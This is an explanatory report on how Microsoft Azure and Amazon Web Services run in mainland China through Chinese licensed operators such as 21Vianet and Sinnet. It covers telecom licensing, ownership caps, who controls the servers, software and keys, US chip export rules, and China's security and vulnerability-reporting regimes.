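# Western cloud services in China: who owns, runs and controls the computing

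## How a foreign cloud comes to run in China, and what control can mean

Microsoft and Amazon offer cloud services in mainland China through Chinese companies, which hold the telecom licences, sign the customers and operate the data centres. The American companies supply software and expertise under contract. This arrangement arose because Chinese telecom law limits foreign ownership of businesses that provide such services. The United States, meanwhile, restricts which chips may go into Chinese data centres. Whether a data centre in China is "foreign" or "Chinese" therefore depends on whether one is asking about the machines, the software, the staff, the contracts or the courts.

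China Briefing's *China's Cloud Computing Market* (2022) defines cloud computing as the on-demand delivery of networks, servers and storage to a large number of users. Its most basic form is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processors, storage and networking over the internet instead of buying them. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds tools for building and hosting applications. Software as a service (SaaS) delivers a finished program, such as webmail, through a browser.

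An IaaS provider fills a building with servers and runs software that divides each server into several "virtual machines". A customer who rents one can install almost anything on it, as though it were their own computer. The provider's software runs in a layer beneath the virtual machines that the customer never touches. There it starts and stops virtual machines, assigns them storage, meters their use and applies updates. Whoever can change, inspect or stop the systems in that layer has administrative access. A company can have this access without owning either the servers or the software.

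Providers group their data centres into regions, and customers choose the region where their work will run. One account usually gives access to regions on several continents. A China region, which is a group of data centres in mainland China that runs a Western company's cloud software, is an exception. It is separate from the company's global cloud and has its own accounts and operator. Nigel Cory (2021), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told a US congressional commission that Amazon had about 7 percent of the Chinese cloud market in the first half of 2020 and all foreign firms together had about 20 percent. Alibaba alone had around 44 percent.

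### The licence and the ownership cap

China's telecom regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), keeps a catalogue of the telecom services that require a licence. Its "basic" half covers telephone networks and satellites, and its "value-added" half covers services that run over those networks. In December 2015 the ministry included cloud computing in the value-added half for the first time, by creating a subcategory called "internet resource collaboration services" under the existing heading of "internet data centre" services. The term covers using data-centre equipment to provide storage, or a place to develop or run applications, over a network and in whatever quantity users need.

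Lawyers disagreed about how far the new wording reached. Stratford, Chen and Luo (2016), in *How China's Draft Regulations Will Control Cloud Services*, thought it could conceivably cover IaaS, PaaS and SaaS. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2016) thought it plainly covered IaaS and PaaS, and arguably SaaS. Morrison & Foerster (2017), in *China Looks To Tighten The Regulation Of Cloud Services*, thought it almost certainly covered PaaS and SaaS but perhaps not pure IaaS. For IaaS, the dispute affects only which line of the catalogue applies, because a company that rents out computing from servers in China needs a data centre licence on any of these readings. Morrison & Foerster expected the ministry to treat IaaS as an ordinary data centre service if it fell outside the new subcategory, and a 2018 compliance guide from the law firm Guantao, *新立法及政策环境下云服务企业的合规问题分析*, lists IaaS among the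 services that need the licence.

Only a company registered in China can apply for that licence. If the company has a foreign shareholder, it must be a foreign-invested telecommunications enterprise, with a cap on the foreign share. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for customers, puts the limit at less than 50 percent. Morrison & Foerster, citing the 2016 version of the regulation, puts it at no more than 50 percent, which would allow an even split.

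The exact ceiling on foreign ownership hardly mattered in practice. Morrison & Foerster knew of no data centre licence that the ministry had issued to a foreign-invested enterprise, even one within the ceiling. Qualifying investors from Hong Kong and Macau were an exception, since a trade agreement with the mainland let them own up to half of a licensed company, but such ventures were rare. Foreign investment was also rare across value-added telecom services as a whole. By Cory's figures, more than 20,000 local companies had licences by 2009, against about 30 with foreign investment, five of them American. Those totals include services much more open to foreigners than data centres were.

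Sources disagree on whether China was entitled to close its cloud market to foreign firms. When it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised to open certain services to them. Cory argues that by classing the cloud as telecommunications, China worked around a promise of equal treatment for "computer and related services", which he says include email, voicemail, online data retrieval and data processing. A guide to data centre investment from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（三）*, shows that China's WTO schedule of commitments lists nearly the same services under value-added telecommunications, where foreigners could own no more than half. Data centres are not on that list, and Han Kun reports the general view that China never promised to open them. Norton Rose Fulbright's lawyers agree. The lawyers' reading of the schedule is the safer guide on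 this point, since Cory was arguing for market access. His wider complaint, that Chinese cloud companies face no comparable barrier in the United States, does not depend on it.

In April 2024 the ministry announced a pilot that raises the ceiling on foreign ownership to 100% in selected areas, according to MSI Global's *China to eliminate foreign investment restrictions in cloud and other telecom services*.

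Before then, the one practical way for a foreign company to enter the market was to have a licensed Chinese company provide the service. Microsoft did this in 2014, when Azure opened in China with 21Vianet, a Chinese data centre company. The catalogue first mentioned cloud computing in its 2015 revision, so the partnership model is older than the rule now used to explain it. The revision confirmed a division of labour that foreign companies had already adopted to get around the older limits on data centres.

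### The 2016 draft on foreign partners

By 2016 these partnerships had a common structure, according to Morrison & Foerster's lawyers. The foreign company licensed its brand and technology to the Chinese licence holder. It kept some control by contract over the service packages, marketing, quality, hardware and software platform, and data. It earned licence, rental or consulting fees. To customers, the service looked much like the one the foreign company offered elsewhere.

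On 24 November 2016 MIIT published a draft notice that would have limited this model, and gave the public a month to comment. Under the draft, a licence holder would have to report its cooperation with a foreign partner to the ministry. The partner could not sign contracts with users, and the service could not carry only the partner's trademark. The licence holder could not lease or transfer its licence to the partner "in any form", illegally give the partner users' personal information or network data, or provide it with premises or facilities for unlicensed telecom business. The law firm Hunton noted that foreign investors who wanted to operate a cloud themselves would still have to form a foreign-invested telecommunications enterprise and obtain a licence.

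Other clauses required cloud platforms for Chinese users, and those users' network data, to be located in mainland China. Any connection to servers abroad had to pass through a gateway the ministry had approved, not a leased line or a virtual private network. Operators would have to register customers under their real names, watch for unlawful content and report it.

In January 2017 officials told the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China that the draft notice was meant to give companies more certainty by defining what was prohibited, according to the Chamber's *Meeting with MIIT on Notice on Regulating the Operation Behaviour* (2017). Foreign companies' lawyers were concerned. Stratford and his co-authors thought the terms called into question most if not all of the existing partnerships. Morrison & Foerster thought the draft did not ban partnerships as such and threatened only those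 with a "thin operator", a Chinese company that lent its name and licence while the foreign partner did the work.

MIIT does not appear to have issued a final version of the notice, though accounts differ. Cory treats it as a measure that the ministry released in October 2016, a month before the consultation draft that the law firms were analysing. CircleID (2017), a website on internet infrastructure, reproduced a passage in which the Office of the US Trade Representative was still calling it a draft in the spring of 2017. The office also noted that elements of the draft had appeared in another measure, on internet access services, which the ministry had issued.

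The draft is better evidence of how the regulator thought than of what the law required. Its central prohibition, on leasing or transferring licences, resembled language that MIIT's predecessor had used in a 2006 notice on foreign investment in value-added telecom services. From experience with that notice, Morrison & Foerster saw at least some risk that the ministry would treat a licence as leased or transferred if the Chinese company was only a front. A foreign company therefore had reason to give its Chinese partner real work, whether or not the draft was adopted.

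### Two companies, and what is left for a third

These rules create two roles. The licensed operator is the Chinese company that holds the telecom licence, signs contracts with customers and runs the China region. The technology provider is the Western company that licenses its software and expertise to the operator. Microsoft's licensed operator is 21Vianet. Amazon has two: Beijing Sinnet Technology for its Beijing region, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) for its region in north-western Ningxia.

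Microsoft describes Azure in China as a physically separate copy of the service, which a 21Vianet subsidiary operates and sells using technology licensed from Microsoft. The product's name, "Microsoft Azure operated by 21Vianet", includes both brands, and customers sign contracts with 21Vianet. The branding and the contracts are consistent with the 2016 draft, although the partnership began before it.

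Western technology companies usually also own a subsidiary incorporated in China. Local incorporation does not make it eligible for the licence, because eligibility also depends on who its shareholders are. Under the long-standing rule, a wholly owned subsidiary therefore could not sell cloud services to Chinese customers or run the region in its own name. It could still employ engineers, do research, advise the operator and support other products. These other activities can be extensive. Oracle, the American database company, entered the Chinese cloud market in 2015 through a partnership with Tencent, and Cory credits it with 14 branches, five research centres and nearly 5,000 employees in the country. He also says Oracle closed its research centre there in 2019, but does not reconcile this with his count of five.

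It is harder for outsiders to tell how much influence the foreign technology provider keeps. Cory stresses that the provider is in a weak position because it has no direct relationship with customers, and every improvement it makes strengthens a partner that may one day compete with it. Morrison & Foerster's description suggests more influence, since a contract can give the provider a say over the platform, the quality and even the data. Both can be true of the same partnership, because an operator that can't maintain the software depends on the provider, which in turn needs the operator's licence to stay in the market.

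### Seven questions about control

"Control" bundles together several powers that different companies, or different governments, can hold at once. Seven questions pull them apart.

1. Who owns the buildings and the machines? One company may own the hall and rent space to another that owns the servers. An owner can sell equipment or remove it, but ownership alone gives no way to see what the equipment is doing.
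2. Who owns the software? In a China region the technology provider does, and the operator uses it under licence. Cloud software needs constant repair and updating, so the power to write updates, or to withhold them, grows more important the longer a region runs.
3. Who has administrative access? The operator's staff may do the daily work and call in the technology provider's engineers for faults they cannot fix. Much then depends on detail: whether someone watches the visiting engineer, how long the access lasts, and who keeps the logs.
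4. Who contracts with the customers? That company sends the bills and can suspend an account. It is also the one that an unhappy customer can sue.
5. Who holds the encryption keys? Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key, which is a secret string of digits. A company that stores scrambled files but has no key can delete them or hand them over, yet cannot read them. The protection is weaker while a program is running, because most processors must unscramble data to work on it, and someone with administrative access may be able to copy it then.
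6. Whose authorities can give orders? A police force or court can put pressure on people and equipment within its territory. It may also claim power over a company based there for what that company does abroad.
7. Who must approve the chips? A government that has no say in the daily running of a data centre may still decide which processors can lawfully enter it.

Of these, the Chinese licence rule fully settles only the contract question. It also encourages companies to give the operator administrative access, because an operator that runs nothing may look like a front. The rule does not by itself decide who owns the software or who keeps the keys, so companies can arrange these differently.

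Scholars have studied this problem as compute sovereignty, a state's ability to govern the computing it relies on. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three layers: the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the cloud provider, and the nationality of the company that makes the chips. A country can be sovereign in one layer and dependent in another. The scheme works well for an ordinary region, such as an Amazon data centre in Germany with American processors. In a China region, the cloud provider has no single nationality, because the company that wrote the cloud software and the company that operates it are from different countries.

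*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on that middle layer. It starts from two principles of international law: the territorial principle, which lets a state claim jurisdiction over conduct within its borders, and the nationality principle, which lets it claim jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, even abroad. A government can therefore have some legal authority over a data centre in another country if one of its companies operates it. To see how often this might happen, the researchers collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but 48 percent when projects were weighted by investment, a rough proxy for computing capacity.

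The estimate is very uncertain because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator and information on projects in China was especially limited. Its definitions are more useful here than its totals. Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it runs a data centre or provides the cloud service there. They started with lists that included Microsoft as an American operator and 21Vianet as a Chinese one, then checked each case by hand. Under their definition, Azure in China should count as Chinese-operated. That matches the licence and the contracts, but it would leave out Microsoft's ownership of the software and any access its engineers have.

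They also distinguish a claim of jurisdiction from control. Several governments may claim authority over the same data centre, but a government's ability to obtain data or stop a computation depends on its power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. An American order to Microsoft may be valid in the United States and still achieve little if only 21Vianet's staff in China can carry it out.

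### The American export rules

The US rules that apply to chips are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The rules apply to the item as well as the seller, so they cover American-made goods wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or are made using American technology. A processor designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan can therefore remain under US rules after a Chinese company has bought it.

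Three kinds of movement may need permission. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as sending a server from Singapore to Beijing. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, so moving a server from a Western company's Beijing subsidiary to a Chinese operator in the same city may count as one. None of the three clearly fits remote access, in which a customer uses a chip over a network and never receives it.

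A licence here means permission from BIS for a particular transaction, and is separate from the Chinese telecom licence. Most everyday goods do not need one. Whether an item does depends on how the EAR classify it, where it is going, who will use it and for what. China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, so the rules are stricter for many items. Some rules also apply the nationality principle through a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, regardless of where the company operates.

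For processors, classification turns largely on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition in each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

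The A100, a processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. Its data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps, and 2 × 156 × 16 is 4,992. With 8-bit numbers the chip works twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. When the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. The calculation excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for work in which the chip can skip zeros.

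Aggregate TPP is the total across many chips, so a server with eight A100s has an aggregate TPP of 39,936. TPP measures only arithmetic, so two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently if one moves data in and out of memory faster.

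## Microsoft Azure operated by 21Vianet

### From the 2012 agreement to the current contract

On 1 November 2012, Microsoft, 21Vianet and the Shanghai municipal government signed an agreement to bring Microsoft's Azure and its online office software, Office 365, to mainland China. 21Vianet, a Beijing company that rented out data centre space, would operate both.

21Vianet (2012) announced that Chinese customers could buy either a version of Office 365 that 21Vianet ran in China, under Chinese law, or one that Microsoft ran from Singapore and Hong Kong, under the law of those places. Since the two versions differed in both operator and location, one cannot tell which of these the companies thought determined which law applied. They did not mention American law, although under the nationality principle the United States could claim authority over data that Microsoft holds abroad.

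Azure opened in China in March 2014 and Office 365 a month later, according to Microsoft. 21Vianet obtained a licence for the telecom regulator's newer cloud subcategory in August 2017. In March 2018 the companies announced an extension of their partnership but did not disclose its terms. *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (Yang, 2018) reported that Azure in China had served more than 100,000 business customers by then.

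Three years later, VNET's *Exhibit 99.5* (2021), a description of the business for investors by 21Vianet's parent group, disclosed some of the terms. The agreement with Microsoft runs for ten years and ends in 2027, so the partners will soon need a new one unless they have already signed it. The service was still running under the same arrangement in the summer of 2026. 21Vianet's *SLA for Key Vault*, a set of service terms dated June 2026, names 21Vianet as the party that contracts with the customer.

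The investor document also says that customers' payments go into an escrow account that Microsoft and VNET administer jointly. VNET keeps an agreed portion and settles with Microsoft every month. Microsoft pays extra when VNET meets certain sales or service conditions. Cory argues that technology providers are weak because they have no direct relationship with customers, but he leaves out this arrangement. Because Microsoft jointly administers the account, it can see what comes in, and VNET would find it hard to hold back Microsoft's share.

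VNET also depends on Microsoft to continue the partnership. In its annual report for 2020, the company, then called 21Vianet, warned investors that Microsoft might change or end the partnership, and that other partners might be unavailable or charge more. Microsoft needs a licensed operator in China, but no Chinese rule requires it to choose VNET.

### The companies behind the name

"21Vianet" in the product's name and contracts refers to Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, which Microsoft describes as a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center. The Beijing company is part of the VNET group, whose parent, VNET Group, Inc., is a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands and traded on Nasdaq since 2011. The parent was called 21Vianet Group until October 2021, and the cloud service kept the older name. The Beijing company has apparently changed its name too, since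 BSI, the British standards organisation, lists a security certificate for "Beijing VNET Broadband Data Center".

VNET's *Form 20-F* for 2023, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives a different chain of ownership, in which Shanghai Blue Cloud belongs to Shanghai Zhiyan Yunwei Technology. VNET controls Shanghai Zhiyan through a subsidiary it set up in November 2020, which suggests that it reorganised the business at about that time, so Microsoft's account may be out of date. VNET's account is probably the better one, because a listed company is legally liable for what it tells investors.

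VNET controls Shanghai Zhiyan without owning any of its shares. It does this through a "variable interest entity", an arrangement common among Chinese internet companies with foreign investors. A subsidiary that VNET owns has signed contracts with Shanghai Zhiyan and its shareholders, and these give VNET the economic benefit of the business and the power to direct it. VNET includes Shanghai Zhiyan's results in its accounts as if it owned the company.

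VNET relies on contracts because the ownership cap that keeps Microsoft from holding the licence also applies to VNET. A Cayman company counts as a foreign investor, even if it has a Chinese founder and headquarters in Beijing. Azure's operator is therefore formally a Chinese company, but its profits go to a foreign-registered group. VNET warns that no Chinese court has tested these contracts and that regulators could disallow them.

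In December 2023, two companies owned by SDHG, a Hong Kong-listed company controlled by a state-owned group in Shandong province, acquired about 650 million new VNET shares, or about 42 percent of the shares outstanding at the end of the year. Their share of the votes was smaller because some of VNET's other shares carry extra votes. VNET's founder, Josh Chen, was still executive chairperson and interim chief executive in May 2026 (VNET, 2026).

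The Nasdaq listing gives American authorities some power over the parent, VNET, which must publish accounts and can be delisted. They have much less power over Shanghai Blue Cloud. VNET tells shareholders that China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments, and that Chinese courts might not recognise an American judgment against the company.

### From registration to a running machine

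Microsoft requires customers of Azure's China region to be legal entities in mainland China. A German manufacturer that wants a virtual machine there for its factory near Shanghai cannot use its existing Azure account, so its Chinese subsidiary has to apply for a new one.

The subsidiary first registers an organisational ID, which requires an internet domain and a phone that can receive a verification code. Chinese law requires online service providers to check who their users are, so 21Vianet, as the provider, must do this. Microsoft tells customers that a company proves its identity with its state-registered business licence.

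A large customer signs an Online Services Premium Agreement with 21Vianet, usually for three years and with a minimum annual spend. If the customer buys directly, 21Vianet bills it in yuan and expects payment within 30 days. The customer can also buy through a reseller, which sets the price and sends the bills, but it must still sign an agreement with 21Vianet. Microsoft is not a party to either agreement.

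The organisational ID then becomes the customer's main administrator account. Its holder adds a subscription, signs in to the Chinese management portal, chooses a region in eastern or northern China and starts the virtual machine. Microsoft says the portal works from anywhere in the world, so an engineer at the German head office could do all this. The holder can also appoint up to 199 co-administrators. They can change or delete the company's own machines but have no control over the layer beneath those machines. A customer that needs more capacity than its quota allows must ask customer support at least three working days ahead.

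If the machine will host a public website, the subsidiary must file the site with the telecom ministry before it goes online, and with the local police within 30 days of launch. 21Vianet may suspend access if the customer misses the police deadline. 21Vianet enforces Chinese internet law on its customers, including foreign ones, through rules like this.

When the service fails, the customer claims compensation from 21Vianet, which checks the claim and decides what it owes. For Key Vault, the part of Azure that stores encryption keys, 21Vianet credits 10 percent of the monthly fee if availability falls below 99.99 percent, and 25 percent if it falls below 99.9 percent. The contract allows no other remedy for missing these targets.

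Customers on ordinary support plans get help from 21Vianet. For those on a premium plan, a senior engineer "from the technology licensor", which is Microsoft, responds. Microsoft therefore has direct contact with some customers, even though it signs no cloud contracts with them.

The manufacturer now has two sets of Azure accounts, one in China and one in Microsoft's global cloud. The two clouds have separate user directories, sign-in pages, management systems and key stores, and a company that uses both must copy its staff list into each. The company can invite a user of one cloud into the other as a guest. Its networks in the two clouds are also separate, because Azure in China treats the global cloud as an outside network. To connect them, the company can rent a cross-border line from a licensed carrier or send encrypted traffic over the public internet.

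Because of this separation, a stolen password for one cloud does not by itself give access to the other. Customers can still send their data out of China when Chinese data law allows it. Microsoft built both clouds on the same technology, so a flaw in its code may well be present in both.

### Servers, updates and Microsoft's engineers

Microsoft's guide for customers contrasts "Microsoft's datacenters" in the rest of the world with "21Vianet's data centers" in China. This wording does not establish who owns the servers, because much of VNET's business is renting cabinets to customers who install their own. VNET also counts some data centres as "self-built" when it owns the equipment but leases the building, and it operates others where it leases both the space and the cabinets. The servers that run Azure in "21Vianet's data centers" could therefore belong to VNET, to Microsoft's China subsidiary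 or to a leasing company.

VNET's descriptions of its cloud business do not identify the owner of the Azure servers. In *Exhibit 99.5*, VNET tells investors that cloud customers run their applications on "our IT infrastructure". The annual reports for 2020 and 2023 have almost the same sentence, with "the" in place of "our". "Our" suggests that VNET owns the infrastructure, but this is weak evidence because the company has not used the word consistently.

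Ownership of the servers would matter if the partnership ended, because the owner could keep them and the other company would have to buy new ones. It would also matter under American export rules. If Microsoft's subsidiary owned the servers, selling them to 21Vianet might count as an in-country transfer.

Even less is public about updates. Microsoft says it aims to offer the same services on Azure in China as on global Azure and that the gap is narrowing, so new code must arrive regularly. Microsoft's customer guides do not explain who installs this code or whether 21Vianet can examine it first. 21Vianet's staff might install finished packages, or Microsoft's engineers might install the code remotely with 21Vianet's permission.

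Microsoft writes the software that runs beneath every customer's machines, whoever installs the updates. An update with a hidden function could copy data or stop a service even if a 21Vianet employee installed it. 21Vianet's main protection would be to inspect the code, but few companies could thoroughly inspect software of this size. Microsoft's statement that 21Vianet operates the service "independently" can be true only of the daily work, because 21Vianet depends on Microsoft for the software.

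Microsoft states in its customer guide that it "has no access to customer data hosted by 21Vianet" in mainland China. But the guide also promises premium customers an engineer from the technology licensor, Microsoft. These statements can both be true if the engineer only gives advice or looks at error logs that contain no customer files.

If 21Vianet's staff cannot repair a serious fault, a Microsoft engineer might need to sign in to the live system. The guide does not say who would approve and monitor this access, how long it would last or who would keep the record. It says that 21Vianet restricts access by its "personnel and subcontractors", but not whether Microsoft can be a subcontractor, and it refers customers to a separate privacy statement for specific practices. The claim of no access is best read as a description of normal operations, and does not show that access is technically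 impossible.

### What "full control" covers

Microsoft's *Azure in China datacenters* tells customers that they have "full control" of their data, by which it means that they know where the data is, control access to it, keep control of it if they leave, and have options to secure it.

The claim about location is the best supported, because the customer chooses the region and both available areas are in mainland China. Outside auditors certify the service under several international standards, which gives 21Vianet a reason to follow its own procedures.

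Customers have only partial control over access. Each customer decides which of its employees and guests can sign in, and 21Vianet keeps customers' data separate. But 21Vianet also promises to restrict its own staff's access, which implies that such access is possible. Operators' staff work in the layer beneath the virtual machines, where the customer can't watch what they do, so the customer relies on 21Vianet's policy, contract and auditors for protection.

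Customers have less control over their data after they leave. A customer whose agreement is about to expire can request up to three more months of access, but 21Vianet must accept the request. Once access ends, the customer relies on 21Vianet to delete any data left on its systems.

The security options make the most difference, and the most important of them concern encryption keys. A customer can put its keys in Key Vault, which 21Vianet runs. It can also use a "managed HSM", a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device that unscrambles data keys inside itself and is built never to release its own keys. That makes it much harder for an employee to copy them. (In one line of 21Vianet's terms for this service, the clock for a failed request starts on "Microsoft's receipt" of it. This looks like wording left over from Microsoft's global terms, and is poor evidence that requests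 from China go to Microsoft.)

Even such a device usually does not protect data in a running virtual machine's memory. A customer could encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key at home, but the cloud could then do little except store them.

"Full control" therefore fairly describes the customer's position towards other customers and its choices in the portal, but not its position towards the operator. 21Vianet can suspend the service, may be able to read data in use, and must obey Chinese law whatever the customer wants.

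### The security grade

Azure in China has an official security grade under China's five-level scheme for classified protection of cybersecurity. English-language sources often call this the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, and Microsoft uses the abbreviation DJCP, from the Chinese. According to Microsoft, an assessment organisation authorised by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, confirmed that Azure met the requirements and rated it at Level 3.

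The five levels rank systems by how much harm would follow if someone damaged them. Level 3 is for systems whose failure would seriously harm public order or the public interest, or would harm national security. Higher levels have stricter requirements, so the grade shows that the authorities consider the service important and that it passed the tests for Level 3.

The national standard behind the assessment, GB/T 22239-2019, requires a Level 3 cloud platform to have its maintenance site in mainland China, and anyone who maintains it from abroad must follow the relevant national rules. It also lets a cloud provider or third party manage a customer's data only with the customer's authorisation. The standard therefore discourages Microsoft from running the region from its American headquarters, but it does not rule out remote help.

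The scheme also gives the police ministry information about the system. Operators file their graded systems with the police, and every year assessors examine how a Level 3 system works. Knowing how a platform is built and defended puts the government in a better position to make demands of its operator, though the scheme does not itself give it the power to read customers' files.

### Reporting software flaws to the government

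Since 1 September 2021, China has also had rules on how companies must handle security flaws in software and hardware. The telecom ministry, the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, jointly issued them. A company that supplies software or hardware in China must report a flaw in its product to the telecom ministry within two days of learning about it. The ministry passes the information to a police notification centre and the national computer emergency team.

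A network operator that learns of a flaw in its systems must check it and repair it promptly, but the two-day reporting deadline applies to suppliers. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's supplier. 21Vianet may therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Azure. It is less clear who counts as the supplier of Azure in China, since Microsoft makes the software and 21Vianet provides the service. If 21Vianet counts as a supplier, it must also report flaws within two days.

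Security specialists object that two days is often too short to write and distribute a fix. The Chinese government may therefore know about a flaw before other users can fix it, and its hackers could exploit it in the meantime. The concern is greater for Azure because the two clouds share code, so a weakness discovered in the China region could also exist in the regions that serve American companies and government agencies. The objection is based on what the rules make possible, not on a known case of a flaw passing through 21Vianet.

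Microsoft has voiced the same worry, warning in its 2022 Digital Defense Report that the rules might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile flaws for use as weapons. Microsoft gives selected security companies early warning of flaws so that they can prepare defences. In August 2025, after hackers had attacked its SharePoint software, it announced that companies in countries with mandatory reporting, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code and would instead get a general written description when the fix came out. This reduces what Chinese security companies learn in advance, but it does not affect what an operator can discover by running Microsoft's software every day.

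## Amazon Web Services in Beijing and Ningxia

It is unclear who owns the servers that run Azure in China. More is known about the Beijing region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at least for equipment from one period. In late 2017, Amazon's China subsidiary sold servers to Sinnet, the region's licensed operator. Amazon opened its second China region, in Ningxia, that December, with NWCD as the operator.

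Sinnet is a Beijing data centre company listed in Shenzhen. American authorities therefore lack the influence over it that they have over VNET, the Nasdaq-listed parent of Azure's operator.

### From landlord to operator

Sinnet rented space to Amazon before it ran Amazon's cloud. In November 2015 Sinnet told investors that a subsidiary would lease racks, the cabinets that hold servers, to Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing), which Amazon wholly owned. The lease was to run for five years from January 2017. Sinnet had to hand over the racks a month earlier, ready for Amazon to install equipment, and would charge less if it finished late or the service fell short. It estimated that the contract was worth between 20 million and 401 million yuan in total. The higher figure equalled 92 percent of Sinnet's 2014 revenue, so Amazon could become a very large customer.

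Under that lease, Sinnet would supply the space and Amazon the machines. The companies changed their roles on 30 July 2016, when they signed an operating agreement. Sinnet explained in a stock exchange filing, *《运营协议》之公告* (2016), that they were adjusting how they provided AWS in order to comply with Chinese law. Amazon's subsidiary authorised Sinnet to run the infrastructure and the cloud platform, using facilities in and around Beijing. Sinnet would sell the service to Chinese customers, answer to them if it failed, and pay Amazon for technical services, support and the authorisation.

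The telecom ministry published its draft notice on foreign partners four months after the agreement, so the draft cannot have prompted it. But the agreement already met one of the draft's main requirements, that the foreign partner sign no contracts with users.

Sinnet's agreement with Amazon lasted two years and then renewed automatically for one year at a time, unless the companies decided otherwise. Microsoft's current agreement with VNET runs for ten years. The short terms let either company reconsider often, but the risk was greater for Sinnet, which listed a change in Amazon's business policy as one thing that could disrupt the deal. Sinnet still told investors that it did not expect its main business to become dependent on Amazon.

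### The 2017 notice on circumvention tools

The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites. Some virtual private networks and similar tools bypass the blocks by sending a user's traffic through another server, and customers can install these tools on rented virtual machines. In the summer of 2017, Sinnet emailed AWS customers about such tools.

Two news reports describe the emails differently. Fox Business' *Amazon to Sell Part of Its Cloud Business in China*, a Dow Jones story, reports that Sinnet asked customers to delete the tools and cited requests from the police and telecom ministries. Fortune's *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017), a Reuters story, reports that Sinnet told customers it would shut down such services on its networks and cited direct instructions from the government. Sinnet may have done both, by asking customers to delete the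 tools and threatening to shut down any that remained.

Amazon's spokeswoman said that Sinnet was responsible for making sure "its customers in China" obeyed local law, and that the notice was a reminder. By her account, the ministries instructed Sinnet, which passed the instructions on to customers. Amazon did not claim any part in the decision.

Sinnet sent these emails about three months before it agreed to buy Amazon's servers, so it could enforce Chinese law without owning the machines. Its power came from being the licensed company that customers had contracts with, and a Beijing company that two powerful ministries could pressure directly. The ministries did not need to order Amazon to do anything, and Amazon would have found it hard to protect a customer from Sinnet.

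The reports do not show whether Sinnet detected the tools by watching network traffic or simply wrote to every customer. They also do not show whether Sinnet's own staff could have shut down a single customer's tool without help from Amazon's engineers.

In its FAQ for customers in China, Amazon Web Services still makes its partners responsible for content, Sinnet in the Beijing region and NWCD in Ningxia. The same website filing rule applies as on Azure, and a customer that runs a commercial information site also needs its own telecom licence. The operators help with the paperwork free of charge and may ask to see the result before the site goes online.

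### What Sinnet bought

Sinnet decided on the purchase on 10 November 2017 and disclosed it three days later, according to TechNode's *New cyber security law prompts Amazon to sell part of its China* (2017). It would pay up to 2 billion yuan, then about $301 million, for "specific operating assets". Marbridge Daily's *Sinnet to Buy Amazon's AWS China Cloud Equipment* (2017) reported that these included servers and other IT equipment. Sinnet planned to pay in instalments, using its own money, bank loans or other sources. The final price may have been lower than 2 billion yuan.

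According to Yicai Global's *China's Sinnet Technology Inks USD301 Mln Deal to Provide Cloud Services*, the seller was Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing). A foreign-owned subsidiary had therefore owned at least some of the Beijing region's servers while a Chinese company operated them. Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Agrees to Sell Some Cloud Assets to Chinese Partner* (2017) placed the assets in Beijing, so the deal did not include Ningxia.

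In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AWS sells China assets to local cloud partner*, Amazon denied selling its Chinese cloud business and said it had sold only "certain physical infrastructure assets". It kept the intellectual property in its services worldwide. The first reports described a much larger sale. Dow Jones wrote that Amazon was selling its entire cloud business in China, then issued a correction. Reuters reported that Sinnet was buying the AWS "unit", although it also quoted Amazon's narrower account. Amazon's account is the better one because it fits Sinnet's own description of the assets and because AWS continued to run in Beijing under Amazon's name.

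After the sale, Sinnet had the licence, the customers and the servers it had bought, but it still needed Amazon's authorisation to use the software. If Amazon had withdrawn it, Sinnet would have kept the servers but lost the right to offer AWS on them. It could have installed other software, but its customers had built their systems around Amazon's services and would have had to rebuild them.

### Why Amazon sold

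Amazon attributed the sale to Chinese law, which it said "forbids non-Chinese companies from owning or operating certain technology" used to provide cloud services. Sinnet said the purchase would help it comply with Chinese law and would improve security and service quality.

A foreign company could not in practice obtain the licence to operate a cloud, but the law was less clear on whether it could own the servers. The ownership cap applies to the company that holds the licence, and it does not obviously prevent that company from using machines that belong to someone else.

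The servers sold to Sinnet were already in Beijing, so the sale did not change where customers' data was stored. The Reuters story connected the sale to laws that took effect in June 2017 and required companies to store data in China, but these laws are a weak explanation for it.

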